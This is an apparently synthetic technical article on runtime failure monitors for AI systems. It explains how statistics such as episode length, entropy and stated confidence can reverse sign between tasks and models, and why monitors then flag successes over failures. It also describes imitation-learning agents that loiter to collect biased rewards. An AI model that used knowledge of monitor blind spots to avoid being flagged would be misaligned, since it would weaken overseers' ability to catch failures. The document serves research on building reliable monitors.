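# When the same behavioral statistic means success in one task and failure in another

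## What it means for a monitor to point the wrong way

A runtime monitor watches an AI system while it works and raises an alarm when the system seems to be failing. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors placed close to a machine-learning model that check for hazardous errors and alert the rest of the system, which can then change what it does. The right answer is rarely available while the system is running, so many monitors rely on a summary statistic, a single number computed from the system's behavior, such as the model's confidence, the variety of its outputs or the length of a run.

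To turn that number into an alarm, the designer also needs a direction and a threshold. The direction is the end of the scale that the monitor treats as a sign of failure, and the threshold is how far toward that end a run may go before the alarm sounds. Some statistics rise with success in one setting and fall with success in another, which is called a sign reversal. A setting here is a particular task together with the model that performs it. Even a direction that seems obvious, such as treating a model's uncertainty as a sign of failure, can therefore be wrong in some settings. A monitor that keeps its old direction after a reversal ranks good runs as worse than bad ones.

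### Episode length in two tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each attempt at a task is an episode, and the number of steps it lasts is a simple summary statistic. Gymnasium, a library of standard practice tasks, includes one task in which longer episodes are better and another in which they are worse. In the first, *Cart Pole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each step earns +1, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart runs off the edge, or after 500 steps. In the second, *Mountain Car*, the agent must drive a car out of a valley to a flag on the hill. Each step earns -1, and the episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps.

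Suppose an engineer builds a monitor for the pole task that ranks shorter episodes as more alarming. If success means lasting to the cap, the monitor ranks the runs correctly, because every failure is shorter than every success. The engineer then moves it to the car task, where failures use all 200 steps and successes are shorter. Length still separates good runs from bad, but the monitor now ranks every success as more alarming than every failure.

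Researchers in imitation learning found the same reversal. An imitation learner gets no reward from the task itself and learns from recordings of an expert. In the adversarial version, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward for that step rises with D. Two common choices for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The choice affects episode length because the reward is implicitly zero once an episode ends. Each further step adds to the agent's total under the first formula and subtracts from it under the second, so the first favors staying in the episode and the second favors ending it.

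In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much the sign of the reward alone can affect performance. They froze the discriminator at 0.5, which gave every step the same positive reward and taught the agent nothing about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. The positive reward formula failed completely on robot-arm tasks that required speed, such as reaching a block in as few frames as possible, even with a discriminator trained on 600 expert trajectories.

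The arithmetic behind such failures is short. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine a perfect discriminator that pays R for each expert action and nothing for any other. They also use a discount factor γ, by which each reward counts for γ times as much as one a step earlier. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate forever between a useless action and an expert one, which is worth

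γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

Loitering yields a higher return than finishing when the discount factor γ exceeds 1 − γ², which happens when γ is above roughly 0.618. At the standard value of 0.99, the return from loitering is about fifty times the return from finishing.

In their experiments on five small grid-world tasks with goals, a constant positive reward produced no successes. A constant negative reward solved the easiest task, walking to a goal square in an empty room, every time. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, includes a three-state task in which the agent chooses between continuing and ending early. One version gives a reward of +1 everywhere and the other −1, so an algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending early looks good only on the −1 version. The maintainers of *imitation*, a software library for these methods, write that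 reward learning in the pole and car tasks comes down to "a single bit: the sign of the reward". They recommend evaluating on episodes of fixed length, so that the length gives no clue about the reward.

Newer methods still require this choice. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) found that their method was initially ill-suited to goal-directed robot tasks because its rewards were typically positive. They subtracted an upper bound to make the rewards negative, in effect using their knowledge of the task to set the direction by hand.

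Although a training reward is not a monitor, its sign plays the same role as a monitor's direction. A wrong sign is easy to see when a learner pushes the statistic as far as it can.

Knowing whether a task is a "survival task" or a "goal task" does not always settle whether a short episode means success or failure. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) identifies a further group of tasks that have a goal but can also end in other ways, such as the agent's death. In those tasks, a short episode may mean either that the agent succeeded quickly or that it failed quickly. One of the grid worlds that Jena and colleagues used requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends as soon as the blue door opens. Agents trained with the constant negative reward solved the empty room every time but never solved this task. In another grid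 world, which has four doors and counts only the red one as success, agents trained on the negative formula had shorter episodes than agents trained on a reward that could take either sign, and succeeded slightly less often (93% against 97%). That gap is small compared with the spread between runs, and it compares training methods rather than runs of one agent, so it is weak evidence about how well a monitor would work. It does suggest that the direction depends on everything that can end an episode.

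### The statistics and how to score them

Most of these monitors use entropy, a subtler statistic than length. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p. If a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one answer 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of confidence that need no access to a model's internals. For verbalized confidence, the model is asked to state its confidence with each answer, and these numbers are averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer. Self-consistency is the share of all samples that gave the majority answer. If four samples out of five answer "12", with stated confidences of 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent,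 verbalized confidence is 87.5 percent and self-consistency is 80 percent.

Stability is how little behavior changes over time or between runs, and nearly every study measures it differently. One simple measure is the share of steps on which an agent repeats its previous action. The sequence left, left, left, left, right has four transitions, and three are repeats, so its stability is 0.75. Strict alternation between left and right gives 0.

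Researchers often compare orderings to see whether a statistic rises or falls with success. When success is a matter of degree, they can use a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and computes ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a run's two ranks and n is the number of runs. If five runs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a statistic and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on quality, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. Reversing the quality ranking changes ρ to −0.8. The rank correlation between total reward and episode length is exactly +1 in the pole task, where the reward equals the length, and −1 in the car task, where the reward is minus the length.

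When a run either succeeds or fails, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random failure gets a higher alarm score than a random success, with ties counting half. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives an example with twenty scored cases, ten from each of two classes. If we treat one class as failures and the other as successes, there are 100 failure-success pairs. The failure has the higher score in 80 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80.

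Flipping the sign of every score puts the 80 correctly ordered pairs in the wrong order and the other 20 in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.20. In general, flipping the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. At a threshold of 0.5, the original monitor catches seven of the ten failures and raises three false alarms, while the flipped one catches three failures and raises seven false alarms. The flipped monitor never flags a larger share of failures than of successes, whatever the threshold. Flach also mentions a rescaling, 2 × AUROC − 1, in which a reversal changes only the sign, here from 0.6 to −0.6.

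### Three faults that look alike

A monitor may perform badly because its statistic contains no information about failure. Failures and successes then get similar scores, the AUROC is near 0.5, and flipping the scores leaves it there. An informative statistic can also have an AUROC of 0.5. Flach points out that this happens when a classifier gives half of one class the highest scores and the other half the lowest. A monitor whose failures are split this way, with the successes in between, would get 0.5 whichever extreme it treated as the warning. Averaging across tasks can hide information too. The short-episode monitor has an AUROC of 1 on the pole task and 0 on the car task, which average to 0.5.

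A monitor can point the right way and still have the wrong scale. Suppose a model states 99% and 98% confidence on two answers it gets right, and 96% and 95% on two it gets wrong. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Its numbers are so high that an alarm set to go off below 50% would never sound. But both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so a threshold of 97% would separate them perfectly. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because verbalized confidence is often mis-scaled and AUROC depends only on order.

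A monitor does worse than guessing only when it ranks good runs as more suspicious than bad ones, which puts its AUROC below 0.5. A statistic that carries no information is equivalent to guessing, and an alarm that always or never sounds is useless but not reversed. A reversed monitor does harm because it directs attention to the good runs and away from the bad ones. Reversal is also the easiest of these three failures to fix, since flipping the sign of the statistic turns an AUROC of 0.20 into 0.80, provided somebody knows that the sign is wrong.

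A value slightly below 0.5 may also be due to chance. AUROC is a rescaled form of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney rank statistic, so we can calculate how much it would vary by chance. With ten failures and ten successes, an uninformative statistic gives values that scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A result of 0.20 would then be hard to attribute to chance, while 0.40 would be unremarkable.

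### What the statistic has to predict

So far "success" has meant whatever the task rewarded. A monitor's designer has to name a specific outcome, because the same direction can be right for one outcome and wrong for another, even on the same run.

Del and colleagues tested how well verbalized confidence predicts a correct answer on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. With a single sample, AUROCs ranged from 0.57 in law to 0.79 in business and engineering. The whole range is above 0.5, but these are averages over three models, so one of the models could still be below 0.5 on some tasks.

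Another outcome is task completion, which the grid-world success rates measure. Safety is a separate outcome. Guerin and colleagues score a system on both mission progress and safety, and judge a monitor by its effect on both scores. A drone that turns back early may do badly on mission progress but well on safety, so whether a short flight is a good sign depends on which score is used.

A monitor can also be used to estimate the benefit from extra computation, meaning whether more samples or longer reasoning would improve the result. If five samples split three to two, the majority answer is shaky, and two more samples could overturn it. If all five agree, two more cannot change the majority answer. Low agreement therefore suggests both that the current answer may be wrong and that further sampling is more likely to help.

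Guerin and colleagues caution that a monitoring approach that works for one model and application is not guaranteed to work similarly for another. There are three views on how to handle direction. The first is to use the same statistic and direction for every task, usually treating uncertainty as the warning, which makes the monitor task-agnostic. The second is to learn the direction separately for each task and model from runs with known outcomes. The third is to ignore direction and measure how far a run lies, on either side, from runs known to have gone well (nominal runs).

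## The view that uncertainty is a warning everywhere

On the first view, low confidence, high entropy and erratic behavior are warning signs in every task, because an uncertain system is more likely to be failing. The best argument for this is mathematical. If a model's confidence is calibrated, a monitor that treats low confidence as a warning can't, on average, rate successes as more alarming than failures.

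### Why calibrated confidence keeps its direction

Let C be the model's confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines perfect calibration as E[Y | C = v] = v for every value v that C takes. For example, when a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 60 percent confidence, 60 percent of them are right.

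The covariance of C and Y is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises:

Cov(C, Y) = E[CY] − E[C]E[Y].

Among answers with confidence v, the average of CY is v × v, so E[CY] = E[C²]. Calibration also makes the average confidence equal to the share of right answers, so E[Y] = E[C]. Therefore

Cov(C, Y) = E[C²] − E[C]² = Var(C).

The variance of a model's stated confidence is positive unless the model always states the same confidence. When the variance is positive, a calibrated model is more confident on average when it is right than when it is wrong.

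Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidence 0.8 and gets eight right, then answers ten more with confidence 0.4 and gets four right. The variance of its confidence is 0.04. The covariance between confidence C and correctness Y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is also 0.04, because E[CY] = (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.40 and E[C]E[Y] = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Mean confidence is 0.67 on right answers and 0.50 on wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.71.

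The same identity explains why a calibrated model benefits from varied confidences. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, starts from a standard formula for the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Var(C) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(C, Y) + (E[C] − E[Y])².

For a calibrated model this reduces to Var(Y) − Var(C), or 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20 in the example. Lower scores are better, so a higher Var(C) means a better forecast.

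Covariance depends on averages and AUROC depends on order, so linking them takes a further result. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) prove that the curve is concave exactly when the chance of the event never falls as the score rises. Calibrated confidence meets this condition because the chance of being right equals the confidence. Its ROC curve is therefore concave, and a concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never falls below the diagonal, so the AUROC is at least 0.5.

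A reversal can therefore happen only if the chance of being right falls somewhere as confidence rises. Overconfidence that leaves the order intact isn't enough, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. But if the model in the example had got four right at 0.8 and eight right at 0.4, the covariance would be −0.04 and the AUROC 0.29. A single drop doesn't always cause a reversal. In a twelve-case example that Gneiting and Vogel use, the event rate drops from one in one to zero in two between neighboring scores, but the AUROC is still 0.78.

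### What the proof does not cover

A calibrated monitor cannot be reversed, but it can still be useless. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the extreme case, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions have zero variance and its AUROC is 0.5. For this reason, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures calibration and ordering separately.

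AI agents' confidence ratings can become better calibrated without becoming better at separating successes from failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. The ratings also became better at separating successes from failures on simulated customer service tasks. That separation did not improve on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and it became worse for some of the newest models.

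Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of cases. For example, a model might give ten answers at confidence 0.8 and ten at 0.4 on each of two tasks. On the first task, it gets six of the answers at 0.8 right and seven of those at 0.4. On the second, it gets all ten right at 0.8 and only one at 0.4. Pooled across both tasks, it is right on 16 of 20 answers at 0.8 and 8 of 20 at 0.4, which is perfect calibration. But on the first task, its more confident answers are less accurate. Anyone who wants the guarantee for a given task has to check calibration on that task.

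A third gap matters more in practice, because many monitors use entropy, while the proof is about confidence in the chosen answer. With two options, entropy always falls as the top probability rises, but with ten, a higher top probability can come with higher entropy. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two options on one question, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. On another, it gives 0.6 to one option and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine, which gives 2.24 bits. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it is right on 50% of questions of the first kind and 60% of the second, even though its entropy is higher on the second. Whether high entropy is a warning is therefore an empirical question even for a calibrated model.

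### Single answers to exam questions

On multiple-choice questions, high entropy usually goes with errors. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) ran DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions in 14 subjects, and computed the entropy of the model's probabilities over ten answer options. The model got 60.7 percent right, and its mean entropy was 0.844 nats on right answers and 1.567 on wrong ones. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum entropy, when all ten options are equally likely, is 2.303 nats.

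Sun used entropy and the top probability to flag uncertain answers for a second attempt. In one model, 42.6 percent of the flagged answers were right on the first attempt, compared with 89.1 percent of the others. Flagged answers were also less accurate in three other models, but the gap varied widely, from about 7 percentage points in Qwen3 30B and 11 in Qwen3 235B to 56 in a reasoning version of DeepSeek-v3.2.

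The DeepSeek gap probably overstates how well entropy separates right from wrong answers to similar questions. Sun's procedure flagged 99 percent of the history questions and 25 percent of the business questions. The model got 14 percent of the history questions right and 81 percent of the business questions. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard the subjects were. The measure also seems to have been coarse. For right answers, the mean and standard deviation of the entropy match those of the correct option's negative log-probability to six decimals. That would happen if the model always split its probability evenly among a few options, so that entropy depended only on the number of those options.

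Results within subjects are less uniform. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well answer entropy predicted errors in each MMLU-Pro subject. For the largest model, Qwen 72B, the AUROC was above 0.5 in all 14 subjects, from 0.67 in history to 0.83 in biology. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, it was 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering. These reversals are small but hard to attribute to chance, which would move the AUROC by only about 0.02 because each of the three subjects has roughly a thousand questions or more. The reversals also depend on the model, since Qwen 72B reached 0.74 on the same physics questions.

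Sychev and colleagues found that entropy predicted errors better on questions that needed little reasoning, and better in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. The second finding gives some support to the view that uncertainty is always a warning, since it suggests that some reversals may disappear as models improve. But entropy predicted errors less well in Mistral than in the much smaller Qwen 1.5B, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

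### Entropy over meanings

In longer outputs, the entropy of the next token mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance, because two programs can differ on every line and still compute the same thing. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording by grouping sampled outputs by meaning and measuring the entropy of the groups. Twelve programs that behave identically have a semantic entropy of 0, however different their text, while an even split between two behaviors gives 1 bit.

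Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested both kinds of entropy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They sampled 12 programs per problem from each of seven models and grouped the programs by their outputs on test inputs. They measured correctness as the average share of hidden tests the programs passed.

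Semantic entropy correlated with correctness at between −0.60 and −0.74 in all seven models. The correlation for token-level entropy changed sign between models. It was −0.43 for gpt-oss-120B and −0.42 for the largest Qwen model, but +0.20 for gpt-oss-20B and +0.27 for Qwen3-14B. Even on the same problems, a monitor using token entropy would have had to treat high values as a warning for some models and a good sign for others, whereas high semantic entropy was a warning for all seven. These correlations were measured across problems, and harder problems may both raise entropy and lower correctness. That could inflate the figures for semantic entropy, but it doesn't explain why the two measures behave so differently.

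Semantic entropy fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that shared an error, so semantic entropy was zero. Wei and colleagues looked at easy problems on which at least three of six samples were wrong. At least five samples shared the same wrong behavior in 49 percent of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31 percent for GLM4-9B. High entropy would still be a correct warning in such cases, but the samples show little or no disagreement for the monitor to detect.

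### Tool calls and robot movements

Uncertainty has also been found to be a warning sign for agents that act over several steps. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a language model's entropy changed when it called a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. They took the difference between the average token entropy in the stretch of reasoning before the call and in the stretch after it. A second language model judged each call good or bad. The study tested two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, search and deeper web research.

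In all six combinations, the average change in entropy was lower after good calls than after bad ones. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, entropy fell by 0.037 after good calls and rose by 0.018 after bad ones. Average entropy both fell after good calls and rose after bad ones in only four of the six combinations. With the Llama model, it fell very slightly after bad calls in mathematics and rose very slightly after good calls in search, so a threshold at zero did not hold across domains. The study reports averages without their spread, and the quality labels come from a model's judgment, so we can't tell how often a change in entropy would misclassify a single call.

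Li and colleagues then used the direction in training by rewarding tool calls that lowered entropy. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.4 percent accuracy across five mathematics and question-answering datasets, against 38.9 percent for the best competing method. This result gives only limited support to the fixed direction, because the reward also depended on the quality of the final answer, so growing confident in a wrong answer did not raise the reward.

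Robots allow a test that doesn't involve language. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) recorded the motor commands of three robot policies (models that choose a robot's movements) in simulation. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned set of discrete codes. Diffusion Policy produces a continuous movement by gradually removing noise, and ACT outputs continuous movements in chunks. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy performed a pushing task, PushT, while ACT passed a cube between two robot arms.

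Gupta computed several statistics per episode and measured how well each predicted failure. The most consistent predictor was the rate of direction changes, or how often a command switches sign. A high rate suggests that the robot is wavering instead of making progress.

| Statistic | VQ-BeT (PushT) | Diffusion Policy (PushT) | ACT (two arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction changes | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
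| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Share of energy in low frequencies | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The numbers are AUROCs, from 100 episodes each for the first two policies and 50 for ACT. The rate of direction changes gave values on the same side of 0.5 for all three. Jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, worked well for VQ-BeT and less well for ACT. For Diffusion Policy it was below chance, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.30 to 0.54, so jerk may be uninformative there rather than reversed. The low-frequency measure is a better candidate for a reversal, because its value of 0.34, from 100 episodes, is nearly three standard errors below 0.5. However, it is also the lowest of many values Gupta computed.

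Gupta attributes the pattern in jerk to architecture rather than the task. Jumps between discrete codes make VQ-BeT's movements jerky when it fails, while Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly, by stalling. The comparison between those two is convincing because they performed the same task from the same starting conditions. The evidence from ACT, which falls between them, is weaker because ACT performed a different task with a different robot. Either way, an engineer could not have known from the task whether to monitor jerk.

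### Confident errors and the search for a better statistic

Treating uncertainty as a warning works least well where models are confidently wrong. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from human writing and repeat confidently. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question, grouped them by meaning and computed semantic entropy. The entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. Across four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

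That signal is weak, but it is still in the expected direction. Results differed more between datasets when the model was asked directly whether its answer was correct. For Qwen2-7B, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets and 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

Defenders of this view can reply that such failures come from a poor choice of statistic, and that under a better one uncertainty would again be a warning. Their best example is the code results, where the signal was unstable until programs were grouped by behavior, and then had the same sign in seven models. Wei and colleagues also pooled samples from two models, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. Among easy problems where wrong programs were common, pooling cut the share with at least five matching wrong programs to 6 percent. Pooling Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the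 signal's correlation with correctness from −0.67 to −0.74. But pairing the two largest models brought no gain over gpt-oss-120B alone.

The reply also works for images. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Uncertainty Guidance for Complex Visual Tasks with MLLMs*, had vision-language models look at many crops of a large picture and answer from the crop that gave the lowest entropy. With the same settings on every benchmark, this raised one model's accuracy at finding small objects from 71.7 to 91.1 percent. But they used yes-or-no questions to find when an event happens in a video, and a confident "no" has the same low entropy as a confident "yes", so they replaced entropy with the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

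In that case, the researchers knew from the form of the question that entropy would not work. They used their knowledge of the task to choose the statistic instead of its sign, but the monitor still depended on that knowledge. In the robot study, Gupta similarly identified direction changes as the reliable statistic after comparing several against known failures, and recommends choosing monitors to suit the architecture. An engineer with a new policy and no record of its failures could not be sure that the same statistic would work.

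The problem of direction may also return with a better statistic. Cho and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, on answers labeled right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 in the four models where semantic entropy reached at most 0.60. On HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, the same probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but the TruthfulQA probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

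## The view that the direction must be learned for each task and model

On the second view, even a well-chosen statistic needs its direction learned for each task and model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied tool calls, make the most detailed case for this view in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*. They measured how entropy relates to an outcome in 18 combinations of task and model, proposed a reason why the sign of the relationship changes, and built a method that learns the sign. However, they predict whether extra computation would improve the result, not failure.

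### Failure and benefit are different targets

Many agents can do extra computation before they act, for instance by trying several actions in a copy of the environment and keeping the best one. This uses a lot of compute, so designers add a gate, a rule for deciding at each step whether it is worthwhile. Most gates trigger when the model is uncertain.

Li and colleagues define the utility of extra computation T in a state s as

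U(T, s) = E[R | a = T(s)] − E[R | a = π(s)],

where π(s) is the action the agent would have taken anyway, T(s) is the action it takes after the extra computation, and R is the total reward for the episode. In the classical theory of the value of computation, this quantity is never negative, because an agent can ignore a result it doesn't like. Here the agent must carry out whatever action the computation selects, so U can fall below zero.

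*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives an example of how far predicting failure can differ from predicting whether a retry will help. A coding agent solves 90 percent of easy issues and 10 percent of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A score based only on the difficulty of the issue predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90. But a retry fixes only 10 percent of the failures on hard issues, compared with 90 percent of those on easy issues, so the score flags the failures that a retry is least likely to fix. Over all runs, the chance that the first attempt fails and a second succeeds is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on hard issues and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on easy ones, so the score carries no information about where a second attempt would add a success.

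Acting on an accurate alarm can even make things worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of multi-step questions, this cost the model MiniMax-M2.1 about 26 percentage points of success even in the best of four versions, while the best version for GLM-4.7 cost nothing. If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

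p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive only when p exceeds d / (r + d). The critic's accuracy is not in the formula, but it can affect r and d.

The correlation between entropy and utility can thus reverse without a reversal in the correlation between entropy and failure. High entropy could be a sign of failure in all 18 settings even if its relation to the benefit from more computation changes between them.

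### Entropy and benefit in 18 settings

Li and colleagues used three small open models and six tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts, and in FEVER it searches for evidence for or against a claim. WebShop is a simulated online store, APPS is a set of programming problems, TWExpress is a text game about household chores, and Plancraft requires a sequence of crafting recipes.

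The extra computation also varied by task. In WebShop the model proposed three complete sequences of actions, simulated each one and followed the best. In APPS it wrote three programs and used the first one that passed the tests. In the other four tasks it took five candidate actions and tried each in five short simulated runs. In every task the candidate was chosen using the environment's own score, which an agent in real use would often not have.

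The table gives Spearman correlations between the entropy of the model's next token and the utility of extra computation.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| TWExpress | −0.290 | undefined | undefined |
| Plancraft | −0.016 | undefined | −0.176 |

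The study's main table lists the three undefined correlations as 0.000. According to an appendix, they are undefined because entropy took at most two values in those settings or the extra computation never helped.

The sign of the correlation differed between models most clearly in FEVER, where the correlation was −0.156 for Phi-3.5 and +0.428 for Llama-3.1, each from more than 800 steps. In APPS, it differed between Qwen3 and Llama. In HotpotQA, the reversal depends on Phi-3.5 alone, because Qwen3 and Llama agree, and Li and colleagues left the Phi-3.5 value out of their main robustness check because its Pearson correlation was too close to zero. WebShop has no reversal. The sign also changed between tasks for the same model. For Qwen3, it was positive in WebShop and APPS and negative in HotpotQA, FEVER and TWExpress.

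Models have different vocabularies, so their entropies may not be comparable. To check whether this affected the results, Li and colleagues replaced each entropy with its percentile, computed in three different ways, and recalculated the Pearson correlations in the 11 settings with the strongest signals. No sign changed, though one correlation became too small for its sign to be clear. Some other values are less certain because the appendix and the main table disagree. For Phi-3.5 in APPS, the appendix gives −0.129 and the main table gives −0.024. For Llama in Plancraft, the values are −0.041 and −0.176. The FEVER values are the same in both places.

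### Two sources of uncertainty

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two situations in which a model is uncertain. In the first, the model has several workable options, such as two sound ways to write a program, and trying them out helps more when it is more uncertain. In the second, its context is too poor to build on, for example because it hasn't found the relevant evidence. Simulated runs then start from the same bad information, and they help less when the model is more uncertain.

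Suppose utility rises with entropy at a slope of β in the states with workable options and falls at a slope of −α in the states with a poor context. If a share p of all states has a poor context, the average slope is

p × (−α) + (1 − p) × β = β − (α + β)p,

which is zero when p = β / (α + β). With slopes of 0.45 and −0.30, the average is 0.45 − 0.75p. It is +0.30 when 20 percent of states have a poor context, zero at 60 percent and −0.15 at 80 percent.

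The share depends on the model as well as the task. A passage that settles a claim for a model with some background knowledge may be useless to a model without it. Changing the model can therefore move p across 60 percent and flip the sign, which is how Li and colleagues explain FEVER.

The formula is exact for slopes if entropy has the same mean and spread in both groups of states. If the groups differ in average entropy and average benefit, pooling them can by itself create or reverse a correlation. Li and colleagues define the poor-context group by its negative slope, whatever the cause of that slope. The model therefore can't be wrong about the slopes themselves, so testing it requires changing the mixture of the two groups.

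Taken literally, the equations do not justify flipping a gate. They have no constant term, so with 80 percent poor-context states the expected utility at entropy H is −0.15H, which is negative at every positive entropy. The best entropy-based gate would then never trigger, and one that triggered at low entropy would still lose a little utility each time. A flipped gate makes sense only if extra computation has some baseline benefit. If the expected utility were 0.12 − 0.15H, for instance, triggering would help below an entropy of 0.8. HotpotQA must be like this, because Qwen3's correlation there was negative, yet extra computation at every step raised its success rate from 49 to 97 percent.

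In an appendix, Li and colleagues use the two-source model to show that a state with workable options and a state with a poor context can have the same entropy and opposite utilities, so no function of entropy can separate them. They conclude that no gate based only on uncertainty can do at least as well as the ungated agent in every setting. As stated, this conclusion is false, because a gate that never triggers does exactly as well as the ungated agent everywhere.

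A corrected version is easy to prove. If every state has workable options in one setting and a poor context in another, any gate that triggers at entropy levels found in the second setting does harm there, and any gate that doesn't trigger at those levels loses the benefit of doing so in the first. So no single rule is ideal for all settings, provided the two-source model is right. An entropy gate might still work if the designer fits its rule to each setting.

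### Learning the direction from paired runs

Li and colleagues propose a method, DIAL (Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning), that begins with 50 practice episodes in the new setting. At each step, a coin flip determines whether the system uses extra computation, regardless of how uncertain the model is. If it does, the system copies the environment and compares the action selected by the extra computation with the agent's ordinary action. It records a 1 if the selected action scores higher and a 0 otherwise. Both runs start from the same state, so the difficulty of the state cannot explain the difference between them.

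The coin flip matters because a gate that collects its own data can miss the evidence that it is wrong. Suppose extra computation helps at 60 percent of low-entropy steps and 30 percent of high-entropy steps. A gate that triggers only at high entropy gathers data only from high-entropy steps, where it finds a benefit 30 percent of the time. That rate might look acceptable, and the data would not show that extra computation helps twice as often at the skipped steps. A classifier trained on this data would have no low-entropy examples to learn from.

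Next, the system describes each recorded state by ten features. Five are the same for every task: the step number, the token entropy, the amount of evidence collected, the number of available actions and whether the agent is about to finish. A language model is given a summary of the practice data and writes code to compute five more, such as whether a store page mentions a price.

The last step is to fit a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight w and estimates the chance of a benefit as

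1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets the unhelpful ones to exactly zero. The sign of each remaining weight is the learned direction of that feature. Suppose the weights are −1.0 for step number and +0.5 for entropy, the constant b is zero, and each feature is measured in standard deviations from its mean. If both features are one standard deviation above their means, the sum is −0.5 and the estimated chance is 38 percent, so a gate with a threshold of 50 percent would not trigger. The positive weight on entropy means that, among steps at the same point in the episode, higher entropy raises the estimated chance. The overall correlation can have a different sign.

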